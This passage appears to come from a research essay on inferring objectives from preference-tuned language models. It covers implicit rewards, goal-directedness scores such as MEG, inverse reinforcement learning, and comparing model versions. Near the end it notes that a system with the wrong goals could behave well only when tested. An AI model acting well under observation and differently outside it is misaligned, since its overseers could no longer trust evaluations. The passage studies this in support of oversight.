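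*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) takes a similar view. It treats the ratio of the target policy's probabilities to the reference model's as the information needed to turn the reference model into the target policy. For version 1, the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 2, or 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 when scaled to add up to 1. In an experiment with synthetic preferences, training without a reference model produced a policy that matched such a set of ratios. The paper shows that the log ratio is the best form of reward if the preference data encode this kind of information. It also describes a test for whether a dataset encodes this information or the target policy itself. Developers could use such a test to choose between the first and third planners in the table, but it would measure a property of their data, not what the network aims for.

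The Bayesian interpretation and the goal interpretation assign the same probability to every answer, so we cannot decide between them from outputs alone. Both could also be right, since evidence might move a model towards text typical of a writer with a certain goal, and the model might then act on that goal when it works as an agent.

### Rewards that predict behaviour

One reply to the objection is that something every network has can still be evidence of an objective. Any set of points on a graph has a best-fitting straight line, but a close fit is still informative. Similarly, every network has an implicit reward, but perhaps only some have one that is simple and predicts what they do in new situations.

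This reply builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Philosophers call such views interpretationist. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on such a view even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, without being conscious or intelligent.

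*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. One can describe a system as a device, by how it responds to inputs, or as an agent, by what it tries to achieve. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "start heating when it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple. For AlphaGo's policy network, the agent description "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's parameters, even though the network only reacts to the position on the board.

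In one version of the calculation, each extra bit in a description halves its initial weight, which is then multiplied by the probability the description gave to the observed behaviour. Suppose a goal takes 20 bits to describe and gives the behaviour a probability of 2⁻³⁰, while a list of responses takes 60 bits and gives it a probability of 1. The final weights are 2⁻⁵⁰ for the goal and 2⁻⁶⁰ for the list, so the goal has about 1,000 times the weight.

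The full implicit reward does badly on this test because calculating it requires both the tuned model and the reference model, while the tuned model alone predicts its own behaviour perfectly. A short summary of the reward, such as "prefer answers that admit uncertainty", could do much better if it predicted most of what tuning changed. The random copy's reward would have no such summary. Rewards from real tuning probably often have one, since small models' log ratios improved larger models' answers, and noise would not have done that.

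The result also depends on which calculations count against a description. Orseau and colleagues warn that if device descriptions are penalized for computing time but agent descriptions are not penalized for planning, everything may look like an agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and a level of competence. For a single decision with n possible actions, these policies have the form

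π_λ(a | s) = exp(λU(s, a)) / Σ exp(λU(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′,

where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. This is the formula for the best policy again, with equal reference probabilities and λ in place of 1/β. The score is

MEG = max E[log π_λ(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where the maximum is over λ and the average E is over the system's actual behaviour. A system that acts at random scores zero. One that always takes the only best action scores log n.

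In their example, a mouse goes towards some cheese 80 per cent of the time and away from it otherwise. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it. The best prediction has λ = ln 2, which also gives a probability of 0.8 that the mouse goes towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

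The score can help distinguish overlapping objectives. Suppose two agents clean up folders, half of which have a backup. Each agent either deletes the files immediately or asks the user, who always says to keep them. Data are lost only if an agent deletes files with no backup.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when there is no backup | 90% | 90% |
| Asks when there is a backup | 50% | 90% |
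| MEG for avoiding data loss | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MEG for asking | 0.08 | 0.37 |

A preference for avoiding data loss predicts agent 1's behavior better than a preference for asking does, and the reverse is true of agent 2. A test that used only folders without backups would have found no difference between the agents. If these were two versions of one agent, the update would have replaced concern for the data with something more like a habit of asking.

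MEG does not change when the utility is doubled or its sign is reversed. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as predictable. Developers who compared only the scores of two versions could therefore miss a reversal of the objective, so they would also need to record the sign of λ.

The triviality objection applies again if the utility can be any function of the system's own actions. With log π(y | x) as the utility and λ = 1, the predicted policy is the model itself, so every language model gets the highest score that its behaviour allows. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not reveal much. The implicit reward is a function of that text. To avoid the objection, researchers would have to define the utility over the text's effects, such as whether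 a program passes its tests or a user's files survive.

A goal that predicts behaviour well may still be the wrong one. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell because reaching the region by accident became easier, but the score for the best-fitting reward stayed high. The best policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked as if only those squares mattered.

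Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any method can solve this problem in general. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and one can always divide its possible goals more finely. They conclude that such scores measure how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it, not an objective property of the system. This is close to Dennett's position, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises as the claim that whether a system is a goal-directed agent has no observer-independent answer. Researchers may still be able to compare two versions by applying the same chosen model to both.

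### Ability, beliefs and what happens inside

A poor score may also mean that a system lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

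In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of the blocks. With three blocks of 5 to 10 centimetres to choose from, a random tower averages 15 centimetres. If the model measures well enough to average 16.2 centimetres but averages 15.9, its score is (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The scores for how fully the models used their abilities were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests they measure a real tendency. The same method could show whether a new version performs better because it is more capable or because it uses its abilities more fully.

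Beliefs are hard to separate from goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an agent's behaviour in one environment may not determine its behaviour in another, even if its goal is known and it always does what it believes is best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects depend partly on blood pressure. In training, the first works for 40 per cent of patients and the second for 60 per cent, and the AI has learned this correctly. It then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. On one causal model that fits the training data, the first treatment works for 20 per cent of these patients and the second for 80 per cent. On another that fits equally well, the first works for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has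 learned cannot predict its choice. Two versions of the AI might therefore choose differently for these patients and still have the same goal.

Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which an observer can rule out some decisions in a new situation. This is easiest when the situation was common in training. Predicting decisions in new situations is therefore a fair test of an inferred objective only if the tester also knows something about the model's beliefs.

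Looking inside the network might supply the missing evidence, but results so far are mixed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the parameters which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks can implement the same goal in many ways, though they acknowledge that the choice of classifier may have contributed.

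In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with activations, the numbers a network calculates as it runs. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in text grids. They decoded a rough map from its activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

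Behaviour alone was harder to interpret. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. These moves could come from an attraction to keys or from a mistaken belief that the key was needed, which would need different corrections. But because the goal in these experiments came from the prompt, finding a representation of it does not show that preference tuning gives a network lasting goals of its own.

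### Rewards of a limited kind

Another answer to the objection is to restrict what counts as a reward, so that not every pair of models defines one. The restriction comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour by assuming a planner.

Without a restriction, inverse reinforcement learning is as trivial as the implicit reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Boltzmann-rational planner, a standard choice in the field, can produce any policy that gives every action a positive probability. It favours actions with higher expected reward, to a degree set by a parameter much like 1/β. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, once this parameter is known, the policy determines the reward up to shaping and changes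 that leave its average over chance outcomes the same. For a model that answers a prompt in one step, the only remaining ambiguity is the prompt-dependent shift.

Suppose instead that researchers allow only rewards that add one fixed amount for a caveat and another for a longer answer. Tuning produces log ratios of 0 for a short answer without a caveat, 1 for a short answer with one, and 0.5 for a long answer without one. Such a reward would have to assign 1.5 to a long answer with a caveat, so none fits if the actual log ratio is 0.2. If tuning changed the network at random, a reward built from ten features would rarely fit the log ratios of thousands of answers, so a close fit would be evidence that tuning had produced a compact preference.

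The strength of this reply depends on which features the researchers include. They may get a poor fit because they left out an important one, such as tone. A good fit supports the claim that the model behaves as if it had a certain objective, but a collection of habits could produce an equally good fit.

The inferred reward is also sensitive to the assumed planner. Skalse and Abate prove that inference with the Boltzmann-rational planner still ranks all policies correctly if the assumed parameter is wrong, but not under any other error. For a language model, these other errors would include using the wrong reference model. They also show that, for all three standard planners, the inferred reward can be far off even if the true planner always produces nearly the same policies as the assumed one. As described earlier, rare answers have this problem, since their implicit rewards can be far off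 even when the policy is almost optimal.

A reward that explains behaviour in one environment also may not carry over to another. Suppose an agent can accept 0.7 points or toss a fair coin, and it usually tosses the coin. Its reward might be 1 point for either side, or 2 points for heads and none for tails. Both average 1 point, so they explain the choice equally well. If the coin is then weighted to land on tails 80 per cent of the time, the toss is still worth 1 point under the first reward but only 0.4 under the second. This matters little for single answers to prompts, but much more for agents that act over many steps in changing environments.

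### Comparing without an objective

Developers may not need to know whether a model has an objective. Even if implicit rewards don't show objectives, they could help developers detect that a model has changed from one version to the next. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, is useful in the same way, because it can show that the file has changed without showing what the change means.

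Comparing two versions avoids some of the problems with planners. If developers assume a planner with the wrong sign, both versions' rewards reverse, and the correlation between them stays the same. Assuming the wrong β for both versions doesn't affect the correlation either. Developers can therefore measure the distance between two versions without deciding whether they pursue a reward well or its opposite badly.

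The choice of reference model affects the distance between two implicit rewards, even though the reference model cancels out of the difference between them. With the original reference model, the EPIC-style distance between version 1 and the version with probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11 is zero, as noted earlier. With equal reference probabilities, the correlation is 0.94 and the distance is 0.17. The policies are the same in both calculations, but the analyst attributes a different part of their behaviour to habit.

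An update can also change the planner, as when developers alter the penalty or start from a different reference model. As with the policy that had three possible origins, we can't tell from the new probabilities whether the reward or the planner changed. Training records can show which changed in the tuning process, but the question may have no answer for the network itself if nothing inside it corresponds to a reward or a planner.

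The reply works for detecting change, but it gives up predicting behaviour on untested prompts, which is what made objectives attractive. If two versions have different implicit rewards for deleting files without asking, the developers have a good reason to investigate, whether or not either model has that reward as an objective. If the rewards agree, the developers know that the versions treat the tested answers alike. To conclude that the versions will also agree on other prompts, they need a reason to think that the same thing produces both versions' behaviour. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could still behave well when this served those goals. Two versions could therefore agree on every test prompt even if only one of them would keep behaving that way outside the test.
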